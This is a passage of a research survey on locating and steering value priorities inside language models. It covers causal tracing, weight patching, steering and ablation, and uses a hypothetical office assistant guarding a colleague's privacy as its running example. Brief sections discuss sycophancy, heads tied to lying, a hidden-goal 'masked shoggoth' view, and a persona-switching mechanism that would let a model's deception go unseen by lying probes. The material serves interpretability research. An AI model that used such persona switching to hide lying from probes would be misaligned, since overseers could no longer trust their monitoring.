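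Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and for each one compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

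ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing itself.

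These results refute the assumption that the traced layer is the best one to edit, but not the trace itself, because the restored state did carry information about the answer in that run. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

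If the same holds for priorities, an edit that makes the office assistant disclose addresses would not show that its priority for privacy was at the edited layer, and a failed edit at a traced layer would not show that the trace was wrong. Researchers have continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used it on a two-layer toy model and edited the first MLP, the layer that tracing pointed to.

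Other work suggests that causal tracing often finds a route through several sites. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) patched models as they processed conflicting information in code. Patches worked best around layer 2 at the words that had changed, around layers 10 to 11 at a few intermediate tokens, and around layers 23 to 26 at the token that produced the output. Each site carries the information at some stage, so the information has no single location.

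### What could have a location

Causal tracing suits facts well because a model can retrieve information about the Space Needle as soon as it has processed the name. A priority matters only when options conflict, so the model may not compute anything corresponding to it until it has processed both the harm to Ruth and the user's wish.

Suppose the office assistant evaluates disclosure as

$$s = b - kh$$

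where $b$ is the benefit to the user, $h$ is the harm to Ruth, and $k$ is how heavily the harm counts. Tracing could find activations that carry $b$, $h$ and $s$. The priority is $k$, which might not be an activation at all, because it could be built into the weights that turn $b$ and $h$ into $s$. Copying a low $s$ from another run would make the assistant refuse, but that run could have had a low $s$ because the harm was large or because the benefit was small.

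An experimenter would therefore have to vary the harm and the benefit separately and look for a state that responds to both. If one more step of harm lowers that state by 2 and one more step of benefit raises it by 1, then $k$ is 2 in those units. Patching that state should also change the reply.

There may also be no single $s$. Several layers could each do part of the comparison, and restoring any one of them would then have little effect. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an observational study of 54 moral prompts, similarly notes that ethics could play a large role even if neurons whose descriptions mention ethics account for little of the activity, because a network can spread moral reasoning over many components. A neuron that ranks high on a list of such neurons may also have no causal effect.

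### Studies of values and rewards

Few studies have applied causal tracing to moral choices or conflicts between values. Some locate components by prediction alone. *Where Paths Split* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads by how well they predict utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties.

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) probed each attention head's output at the end of a question and answer to predict whether the answer was honest, harmless, helpful and so on. Then they suppressed the 15% of heads that best predicted each quality. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, but only to 41% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The results for harmlessness were weaker, and in two of the six models, suppressing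 random heads reduced harmlessness more on one of the two tests.

The sets of heads also overlapped, so suppressing those for honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness affected the other two qualities. Suppressing the heads selected for verbosity and complexity made little difference. Ma and colleagues applied their probes to finished answers, so the probes identify heads whose activity reflects whether an answer is good. A head involved in trading off honesty against helpfulness could behave quite differently.

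In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) came closer to tracing a trained preference. He used 80 pairs of responses that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. He copied activations from the tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated there.

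The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one small pair of models, and a regression meant to identify the important layers selected only layer 8, with a negative coefficient (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a smaller gain. The small effects in late layers are also puzzling, because replacing the whole residual stream near the end of the network should produce nearly the same output as the tuned model.

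Reward models look easier to study because their output is already an evaluation: they score responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each layer adds to it directly. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these direct contributions with the effects of patching between preferred and rejected responses. In the reward model Skywork, the last three MLPs usually contributed most directly. Patching instead had the largest effects in the first layers for a pair that differed in helpfulness, and in middle attention layers for one that differed in correctness. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for a second model, ArmoRM.

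Nadaf patched only one pair for each of three qualities, and the largest effects look suspicious. Patching Skywork's first MLP changed the score by 30.3, while the scores of preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set differed by only 6.4 on average. The patch combines the words of one response with the first MLP's output for another, so it may have produced a state that no real response would. The direct contributions are also limited because they exclude any effect a layer has through later layers.

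Traces of simpler tendencies differ in how concentrated the effects are. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time in cases where a cue, such as a suggested answer, had swayed the model's reply, and found a small set of important heads in the middle and late layers of several model families. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that the most important heads for lying were in layers 13 to 15. But in *It's How You Ask* (2026), which patched whole layers using 1,034 pairs of prompts with different gender-associated language, the effect was between 6.4 and 6.6 across the first eight layers and still 5.4 at layer 22. That study measured how far the output distribution moved in any direction, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

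### Where training wrote the signal

Causal tracing can identify a component as important when it only passes on a signal from elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish components that produce a signal from those that pass it on by copying weights instead of activations. They take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, give both the same input, and copy the weights of one component $c$ from the tuned model into the base model.

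To measure the result, they first find the direction that distinguishes activations for a prompt with an instruction from those for the same prompt without it. Let $F$ be how closely an activation points in this direction. The effect of the copied weights is

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over inputs. A value of 1 means that the component's weights alone recover the whole difference between the models.

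Sun and colleagues' main example is an instruction to answer in capital letters, tested on Llama-3.2-3B. Copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, and disabling the early neurons also hurt it. Restoring those heads in the base model recovered little performance, but restoring the neurons recovered much more. The researchers infer that the neurons help create the signal and the heads gather it and pass it on.

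They also worked backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supplied them. Across six instructions, these neurons overlapped with the ones found by weight patching by 35% on average, and by 54% for the best-matching head. The overlap is substantial, but the signal may also have other sources.

Sun and colleagues chose the six instructions because their directions could steer the model reliably, so the results may not extend to instructions that the model represents less simply. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours on the smallest model, so they mostly screened neurons with a gradient approximation. This approximation recovered 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model but only 49% in one with 13 billion parameters. Copying one component can miss weights that work only in combination. Disabling a small group of early neurons sometimes caused a sudden collapse,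 although no single neuron explained the behaviour.

Instruction following is also one of the rival explanations for the office assistant's discretion. To study a priority for privacy this way, researchers would need versions of the assistant from before and after the relevant training, and a measure of how much harm to Ruth lowers the assistant's evaluation of disclosure. They could then test which weights change $k$, the importance of the harm, and which activations carry its result.

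## Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation change a model's activations along a direction that researchers believe represents a concept, such as harm to a third party. Steering shifts the activations along that direction, and ablation removes their component along it. Unlike activation patching, neither method requires a second prompt that produces the desired state.

### Finding a direction

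The simplest method is a difference of means. For the office assistant, a researcher could record activations from a set $A$ of requests where disclosure would harm somebody and a set $B$ where it would harm nobody, then subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} x_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} x_j$$

Anything else that differs on average between the sets also ends up in $v$. If the harmful requests are longer, $v$ partly encodes length.

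The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the direction, as they did for Gilg and colleagues' preference vector. A third method multiplies the difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each set. This gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot even within a set.

These methods can produce very different vectors from the same data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts whether the model will follow the operator's system prompt or the user when their instructions conflict, such as when one asks for JSON (a data format) and the other for plain prose. Each method predicted the outcome well at its best layer, with accuracies of 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for probe weights and 0.97 for the corrected difference. But the average cosine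 was only 0.07 between the difference of means and the probe weights, and 0.02 between the difference of means and its corrected version, so these pairs of vectors were nearly at right angles.

### Adding, clamping and removing

When $v$ has length 1, the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along $v$. The table shows how three interventions change this readout in an invented example. Before any intervention, the readout is 2 for a request for Ruth's home address and −4 for a request for her desk number.

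| Intervention | New activation | Home address | Desk number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with strength 3 | $x + 3v$ | 5 | −1 |
| Clamping to 5 | $x + (5 - v \cdot x)\,v$ | 5 | 5 |
| Ablation | $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ | 0 | 0 |

Adding keeps the difference between the two requests, while clamping erases it. Ablation is the same as clamping to zero.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, however, that zero is not necessarily neutral. If the readout is usually around −4, setting it to 0 pushes the model towards privacy. Mean ablation avoids this by using the average value over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the value from a contrasting prompt, which makes it a form of patching. Ahmad and colleagues describe the kinds of ablation as different doses of the same intervention, with the data determining the size of each dose. Two researchers who both report "ablating" a direction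 may therefore have pushed the model by different amounts.

### Sufficient pushes and necessary directions

Steering tests whether pushing the model's activations along the direction is enough to change the choice. If adding a privacy vector makes the assistant withhold Ruth's desk number, later layers respond to that vector, but this doesn't show that ordinary refusals arise the same way. Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the direction. If the assistant still protects Ruth's address after the researcher removes the direction, the direction wasn't necessary for that behaviour.

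Steering and ablation often disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, the effect of inserting a signal at a site puts no limit on the effect of removing the site, and vice versa. One example is an OR circuit, in which any one of several signals is enough to produce the output.

Ablating a single direction is also a weaker test than it looks. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a network stores the same value $y$ in two coordinates, $x = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. In both cases $y$ is still present, so neither result shows whether the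 network needs it.

Jiang found this pattern in small networks that track simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested. Removing the probe's direction reduced one network's accuracy on brackets by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, until no linear probe did better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the drop could come from losing other information that the removed directions carried, a problem that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found in BERT.

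Gemma may therefore still need the information that the preference vector carries, even though removing only that vector hardly changed its choices. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that removing several directions at once would be a stronger test.

Ablation sometimes changes behaviour sharply. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed a direction that distinguishes Chinese from English from a small Qwen model while it was writing in Chinese. This had little effect in early and middle layers, but at the last layer it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176. Since the last layer feeds straight into the scores for the next token, the ablation may have suppressed Chinese words without affecting how the model selected its language.

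### Controls

Adding any sufficiently large vector can change a model's output, so researchers compare the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length. In the same Qwen model, steering from English towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) steered which of two documents a Qwen model based its answers on. The share of answers based on the second document was 51.5% without steering, 74.7% when the vector was added and 32.2% when it was subtracted. With a random vector, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%.

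In ablation, a random control direction must match the probe's direction in variation as well as length, because removing a direction along which the activations hardly vary changes almost nothing, whatever it encodes. Jiang therefore also compares probe directions with random ones that carry a similar amount of variation. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction carried no more variation than a random one, and removing it reduced accuracy by 0.02%. Removing the whole subspace destroyed almost all of the model's performance.

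Researchers should also vary the strength of the steering. A real effect should grow as the steering gets stronger and reverse when the steering direction is reversed. Without steering, Llama followed the operator's instructions in 13.2% of conflicts. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered it towards those instructions, the figure rose to 39.5% at strength 5, 45.6% at strength 6 and 53.0% at strength 7, then levelled off. By strength 10, the model was repeating itself badly.

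Pairs of options should appear in both orders here too, because a steering vector may simply favour the letter A.

Steered output also has to remain coherent. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied one of their vectors, their automatic checker counted 27.6% of replies as following the operator, twice the normal rate, but 98.3% of all replies were repetition loops. They therefore calculated their rates only from replies that passed a quality check. This creates a smaller problem, because strong steering may leave only the easier cases intact. Steering can also unintentionally change other behaviour, including a model's safeguards.

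### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the largest model in which researchers have published work on steering preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The stories were about characters who felt the emotion, but did not use the word itself. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, so that the vectors would reflect less of the ordinary variation between texts.

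To measure preferences, they wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from a pair labeled A and B. The 4,032 questions covered every pair in both orders. They compared the model's logits for the two letters and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

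They then asked how the model would feel about each activity and recorded how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

For the steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues divided the activities into two halves and added a vector only to the words describing activities in one half. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of these activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303.

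They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Steering changed preference more with vectors whose activity had better predicted preference, with a correlation of 0.85. This is stronger evidence than either result for a single vector, because a general disturbance would not produce effects in proportion to the vectors' earlier correlations. Much of the pattern reflects how pleasant each emotion is. A language model's ratings of the emotions' pleasantness correlated at 0.76 with how well their vectors predicted preference.

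The steering strength is a concern. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as a typical activation across several middle layers, while Gilg and colleagues needed only 6% of that length at one layer. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the steered model to describe the activities, a strength of 0.3 changed the attitude its descriptions expressed. Under the "hostile" vector, for example, it generated the claim that people who explain science simply are exposing their own ignorance. At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, the reply was a string of insults that did not mention science. The model may therefore have been rating something other than the activity it was given. The pattern across 35 vectors does not rule this out, because a vector that replaces an activity with something pleasant should also raise its score.

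These are also stated choices, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, stated choices did not affect the quality of models' work. Like steering with the preference vector, the push changes an option's rating directly, so it does not test how the model trades one value against another.

### A test of ranking between values

Che and Wu (2026) studied such trade-offs directly in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, privacy conflicts with the user's autonomy because the user wants to publish the details of a friend's breakup in a newsletter and says the friend agreed. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100. Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the two scores, which ranges from −100 to 100.

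Their method has three steps. They fit a direction for each pair of values that predicts the outcome from the activations. Next, they find the single axis $a$ that these directions have most in common. Finally, they give each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$, called its loading, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction points along the axis. The predicted outcome for values $i$ and $j$, which they call the priority margin, is

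$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(a \cdot x)$$

We can use the loadings to predict the outcomes of conflicts that are not in the data. For example, if the loadings for privacy and honesty are 0.8 and 0.5 above the loading for helpfulness, then privacy must be 0.3 above honesty, even if the data include no conflict between the two.

Che and Wu tested this by leaving out one pair at a time in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the readout ranks a randomly chosen response that favours the first value above one that favours the second. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The five models' averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. A readout based on the difference between refusals and other responses did worse in all four models where they could construct one, although in the smallest the gap could be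 due to chance.

Different conflicts between values therefore have something in common inside these models. But the AUROCs are weak evidence of how the models rank the values. With a single axis, only the sign of $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$ affects the AUROC for a pair, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. In one model, the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet the AUROC for that pair was 0.93. The loadings were also fitted to judged responses, so they need not correspond to $k$, the weight that the office assistant gives to harm when it evaluates disclosure.

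The readout in this test also covered the whole response, so it could partly reflect what the model had already written. In a separate test, Che and Wu read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the response began. Using labels from the pair they were predicting, they got AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier given only the text reached 0.68 to 0.70, so the activations contained information about the coming trade-off that was hard to get from the words alone.

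For steering, they used Qwen2.5-7B and clamped the activations at layer 12 to a positive or negative value at every token. They measured the swing, which is the average judged outcome under the positive clamp minus the average under the negative clamp and has a maximum of 200 points. Over eight pairs, composed directions, which were built without labels from the pair being tested, produced an average swing of 42.8 points. Directions fitted to the pair itself produced 59.0 and random directions 3.2, though individual random directions sometimes had large effects. Coherence was 85 out of 100 with the composed directions and 88 with the random ones, so incoherent output is unlikely to explain the difference in swing.

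Directions fitted to one pair of values also worked on other pairs, producing a swing of more than 10 points the intended way in 86% of 90 combinations. Che and Wu take this as support for a shared component. It also suggests that steering may not change how the model ranks two particular values. If a direction fitted to honesty against helpfulness also makes the model favour privacy over autonomy, it may simply make the model more protective and less accommodating.

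The results for conflicts between two protective values fit this suspicion. An example is honesty against privacy, where a manager asks the office assistant whether Ruth is ill and Ruth has asked it not to tell anybody. The directions for nine pairs involving helpfulness or autonomy all pointed clearly along the shared axis, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.65, compared with 0.00 to 0.32 for conflicts between protective values. When Che and Wu resampled the requests for fairness against privacy, the predicted sign agreed with the fitted direction in only 39% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

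Poorer data may be partly responsible. In the Qwen models, the judge found a clear winner in 81% of responses for the original ten pairs but in only 46% for six added pairs of protective values. Che and Wu did not steer those six pairs. Of the eight pairs they did steer, only honesty against wellbeing set two protective values against each other, and steering had a small effect on it.

The request for Ruth's address sets privacy against what the user wants, and the method works best on conflicts of this kind. But general caution could also lead the model to withhold the address, so success there would not distinguish a priority for privacy from general caution. The question about her illness would be a better test, because caution alone does not determine the answer.

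### Value concepts and moral questionnaires

Two other studies steered models with directions for single values. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes in six open models, using abstract passages about ten values such as equality and curiosity. The probes also detected the values in stories that did not name them. Adding a probe's weights to the activations made the models more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the action associated with it. It did not change their judgments of abstract passages. The researchers suggest this may be because abstract values act as stable anchors.

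A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages, so steering could do little to change their answers. The researchers had removed such cases from the tests with events and decisions. Their steering results for decisions are relevant to priorities, but a vector that makes the concept of curiosity more active in a model could make the curious option more likely without making curiosity a higher priority.

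In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered fourteen models along difference-of-means directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) while the models answered a questionnaire about those concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers changed almost linearly with steering strength. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer for each combination by how well it showed this pattern.

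The directions already separated the concerns in all seven base models, but post-training changed how strongly steering worked. The effect was two to four times weaker in the post-trained Qwen models than in their base versions, and more than three times stronger in post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Rating how much one cares about fairness does not require giving anything up for it, so these results are more about moral concepts than about priorities among them.

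### Readable but not writable

A direction that predicts behaviour well can have little effect when used to steer it, as with the preference probe on Qwen-3.5-122B. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering experiment, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the operator only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Averaging four probes, each fitted to a different conflict, produced a vector that raised it to 53.0%. None of the four probes worked nearly as well alone, and the average had no effect in two of the eight conditions.

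Sometimes the activations contain information in a form that a single steering vector cannot change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five kinds of fact at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A small neural network could read all five from the activations, but they did not line up with the directions that the model converts into words, and steering had no effect. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's output layer cannot read the answer from the activations at that point. A failed readout therefore does not prove that a state has no influence.

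In other cases, steering works but affects more than its target. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a signal for certain failures on medical questions, but 88% of it overlapped with activity needed for the task. Erasing the signal reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question was also unrelated to how much steering changed the answer.

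Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gives the clearest example of this problem. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in separate conversations, that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven such topics, the model usually agreed with both claims. He then calculated the difference between its average activations when disagreeing and when agreeing, and added this difference to its activations at layer 8.

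Steering reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. A standard evaluation would have measured only this and counted the vector as a success. Buchan also tested true statements, such as that the Earth is round, and agreement with those fell by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often (93% and 96%), so different starting points do not explain the gap. The loss also depended on the prompt. When he replaced the instruction to talk like a friend with a neutral one and used weaker steering, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%.

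The activations differed between the two kinds of agreement. Their main directions of variation overlapped much less than those of randomly divided groups (0.15 against 0.32, where identical subspaces score 1). But the steering vector had almost equal components in both subspaces. Buchan concludes that a distinction may be detectable in activations even when changing those activations can't control it.

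Buchan's experiment supports a narrower claim. He built the vector from agreement of every kind and, as expected, it affected every kind. A vector built from the contrast between sycophantic and factual agreement might have been more selective. Buchan also suggests trying individual attention heads, because their signals may mix in the residual stream.

The same two-sided test would work for a privacy vector in the office assistant. As with patching, adding the vector should not make the assistant refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it should make the assistant reveal Ruth's address but leave it just as careful about medical advice.

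## Whose priority it is

Even a privacy vector that passed this two-sided test might not represent a priority of the office assistant. The network that generates the assistant's replies also generates other characters' words, predicts what users want and describes the world, and it may use evaluative states in all of these tasks.

### Four readings of one state

Suppose researchers find an internal state that is low for disclosing Ruth's address, and lowering it further makes the assistant even less likely to disclose. The state could be any of the following:

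- The network's standing priority. The network disfavours disclosure whichever character it is writing for.
- The current persona's priority. The network represents that this discreet assistant disfavours disclosure, and would represent something else for another character.
- A model of what somebody else wants. The state represents that Ruth would object, and the assistant takes her wishes into account.
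- A property of the option. The state marks disclosure as harmful, much as another state might mark a street as noisy, without specifying who minds.

Three experiments are enough to tell every pair apart, at least in principle:

| Experiment | Network's priority | Persona's priority | Ruth's wishes | Property of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast the model as a gossip who loves passing on addresses, and read the state | Low | High | Low | Low |
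| Have Ruth ask the assistant to share her address while a court order forbids it, and read the state | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Cast the model as a villain who enjoys harming people against their wishes, lower the state, and record the choice | Discloses less | Discloses less | Discloses more | Discloses more |

The gossip case isolates the persona's priority, and the court order case isolates Ruth's wishes. Only the villain case distinguishes the network's priority from a property such as harm. Lowering the state should make disclosure more attractive to the villain if the state marks harm, but less attractive even to him if the state is the network's own evaluation.

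By these tests, the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma looks most like a persona's priority. Its readout partly follows the persona, and raising it for a harmless task made even the evil persona choose that task. But the table rests on the assumption that the network represents the world the same way in every role. A network writing as a gossip might also represent disclosure as harmless, in which case the state would rise even if it only marks a property.

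### One agent or many characters

A network can have a standing priority only if it has goals beyond those of its characters. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection account, leave open whether it has such goals and describe a range of views. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named for an alien monster, in which the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters inside it.

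The operating-system view predicts that a preference probe's readout will change with the character the model is playing, that the states it reads will resemble those the base model already used for people in stories, and that no fixed preferences will remain once we account for the characters. The shoggoth view predicts a constant component underneath every persona that also affects text in which no character is choosing anything. A readout that reverses under an evil persona doesn't refute the shoggoth view, because an agent playing a villain would still need to represent what the villain wants.

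Gilg and colleagues looked for a constant component that resembles the Assistant. They applied each persona's probe to another persona's activations, removed what those two personas' preferences could explain, and compared the remainder with the other personas' preferences. The mathematician's preferences fit best. The Assistant's came second, about level with those of two other personas. This is evidence against an Assistant hidden beneath every persona, but weaker evidence against a shoggoth, whose preferences might not resemble those of any persona in the test.

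Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result of a coin flip, which nobody in the text chooses. In one version, a user's message asks the model to solve a probability puzzle about dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

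This result counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which post-training leaves a pure text predictor. But Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations for it: the network may have absorbed the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may predict that stories will go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything it writes. Repeating the experiment with the model cast as an evil character would partly distinguish these explanations. If the coin then favoured the poisoning script, a fixed preference of the network would be an unlikely explanation. If it still favoured the dice, the preference could belong to the network or have carried over from the default Assistant.

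Other behaviour counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a code notebook and continued the file. Marks and colleagues typically see no more sign of coherent goals in such text than in text from a base model.

They also describe an intermediate "router" view, on which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. A probe for lying would detect nothing, because neither character lies. A preference probe could miss a priority in the same way, because each character's evaluations would look ordinary and the priority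 would be in the mechanism that switches between them.

Even "the network" could mean several things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which entity a language model's mental states would belong to, if it has any. Their strongest candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, and the mechanisms that produce a persona across all conversations. The choice affects how far a finding about a priority extends. If the priority for privacy belongs to a persona, it may disappear mid-conversation if the persona changes.

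### States that change with the role

Lampinen and colleagues found that directions for factual and ethical answers can reverse within a conversation. In one of their scripts, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The factuality direction reversed for questions about chakras, and Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readout moved back substantially but did not fully recover.

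Lampinen and colleagues replayed this conversation as though Gemma had written it. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma actually took part in had a similar effect to a replayed one. The researchers interpret the changes as role-playing, not as changes in what the model believes. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

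The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" in an empty conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. The conversation about consciousness didn't cause this reversal. A direction may therefore not have the same effect in two personas.

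Their evidence about causes is limited, though. They read the factuality states while the model was processing an answer already in the text, so those states could not have produced that answer. The steering experiment used states at a different token, so the reversals don't show that the reorganised states drive the model's choices.

Beckmann and Butlin found that one direction may also describe different people at different points in a conversation. They took readings from Qwen3-32B along the "assistant axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons, during a conversation that gradually leads the model to present itself as conscious. When they kept the model near the Assistant's end of the axis during its own replies, the readings on the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the axis describes the user on those messages. If so, a probe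 may measure the Assistant in one turn and the user in the next.

In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the model's KV cache. This cache stores two vectors that attention computes for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and retrieve information. They shifted the entries for the model's earlier replies along the assistant axis by about 15%, without changing any words, and then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a language model every time with the edited one. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through states that do not appear in the text.

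### Two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such stored states can affect a later choice. For each of seven open models, they built a difference-of-means vector for valence from 224 short passages about positive states, such as relief, and 224 about negative ones, such as dread. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most.

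Each session used two arbitrary labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Over twelve turns, messages placed the model in each zone six times and asked for a few sentences about its present experience there. During the turns for one zone, picked at random, the experimenters added the valence vector at a dose $d$ between −1 and 1. They then switched the steering off and asked in which zone the model would continue. The choice margin is

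$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of naming the steered and unsteered zones, and $c$ is the cache the model uses when it chooses. A positive margin favours the steered zone.

Steering could affect the margin by changing what the model writes. In one session with negative steering, OLMo-2-32B described an oppressive silence and flickering lights in one zone and a lively city in the other, and then chose the city. It could have done so just by reading its own descriptions. Berg and Kaiser call this route the text channel. To measure it, they processed the finished conversation again without steering and calculated the margin from the new cache, $c_{\text{uns}}$. The original cache, $c_{\text{orig}}$, also contains keys and values that the model computed under steering. Any additional effect comes through what they call the hidden-state channel:

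$$\Delta m = m(c_{\text{orig}}) - m(c_{\text{uns}})$$

In 300 sessions with OLMo, the margin rose with the dose through the text channel, and the hidden-state channel generally added to it. But a steered cache might have an effect only in combination with text written under steering. So in a second design, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The experimenters then processed the same conversation at different doses, adding the vector only during the turns for one zone, so that only the cache differed between conditions.

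In one such session, full positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by almost six. If the two labels are the only possible answers, the probability rises from 86% to 97%, so the model would usually have chosen that zone even without steering. Over 160 sessions with OLMo, the average margin rose steadily with the dose. In most models, the size of the effect did not differ detectably between the two designs, and in the other three it differed by 11 to 16%.

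The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models. In Qwen3-32B, it was distinguishable from the effects of random directions only when the model was asked which zone to avoid. Gemma-3-27B tended to turn away from a steered zone whichever way the experimenters had steered it.

### Checks on the hidden effect

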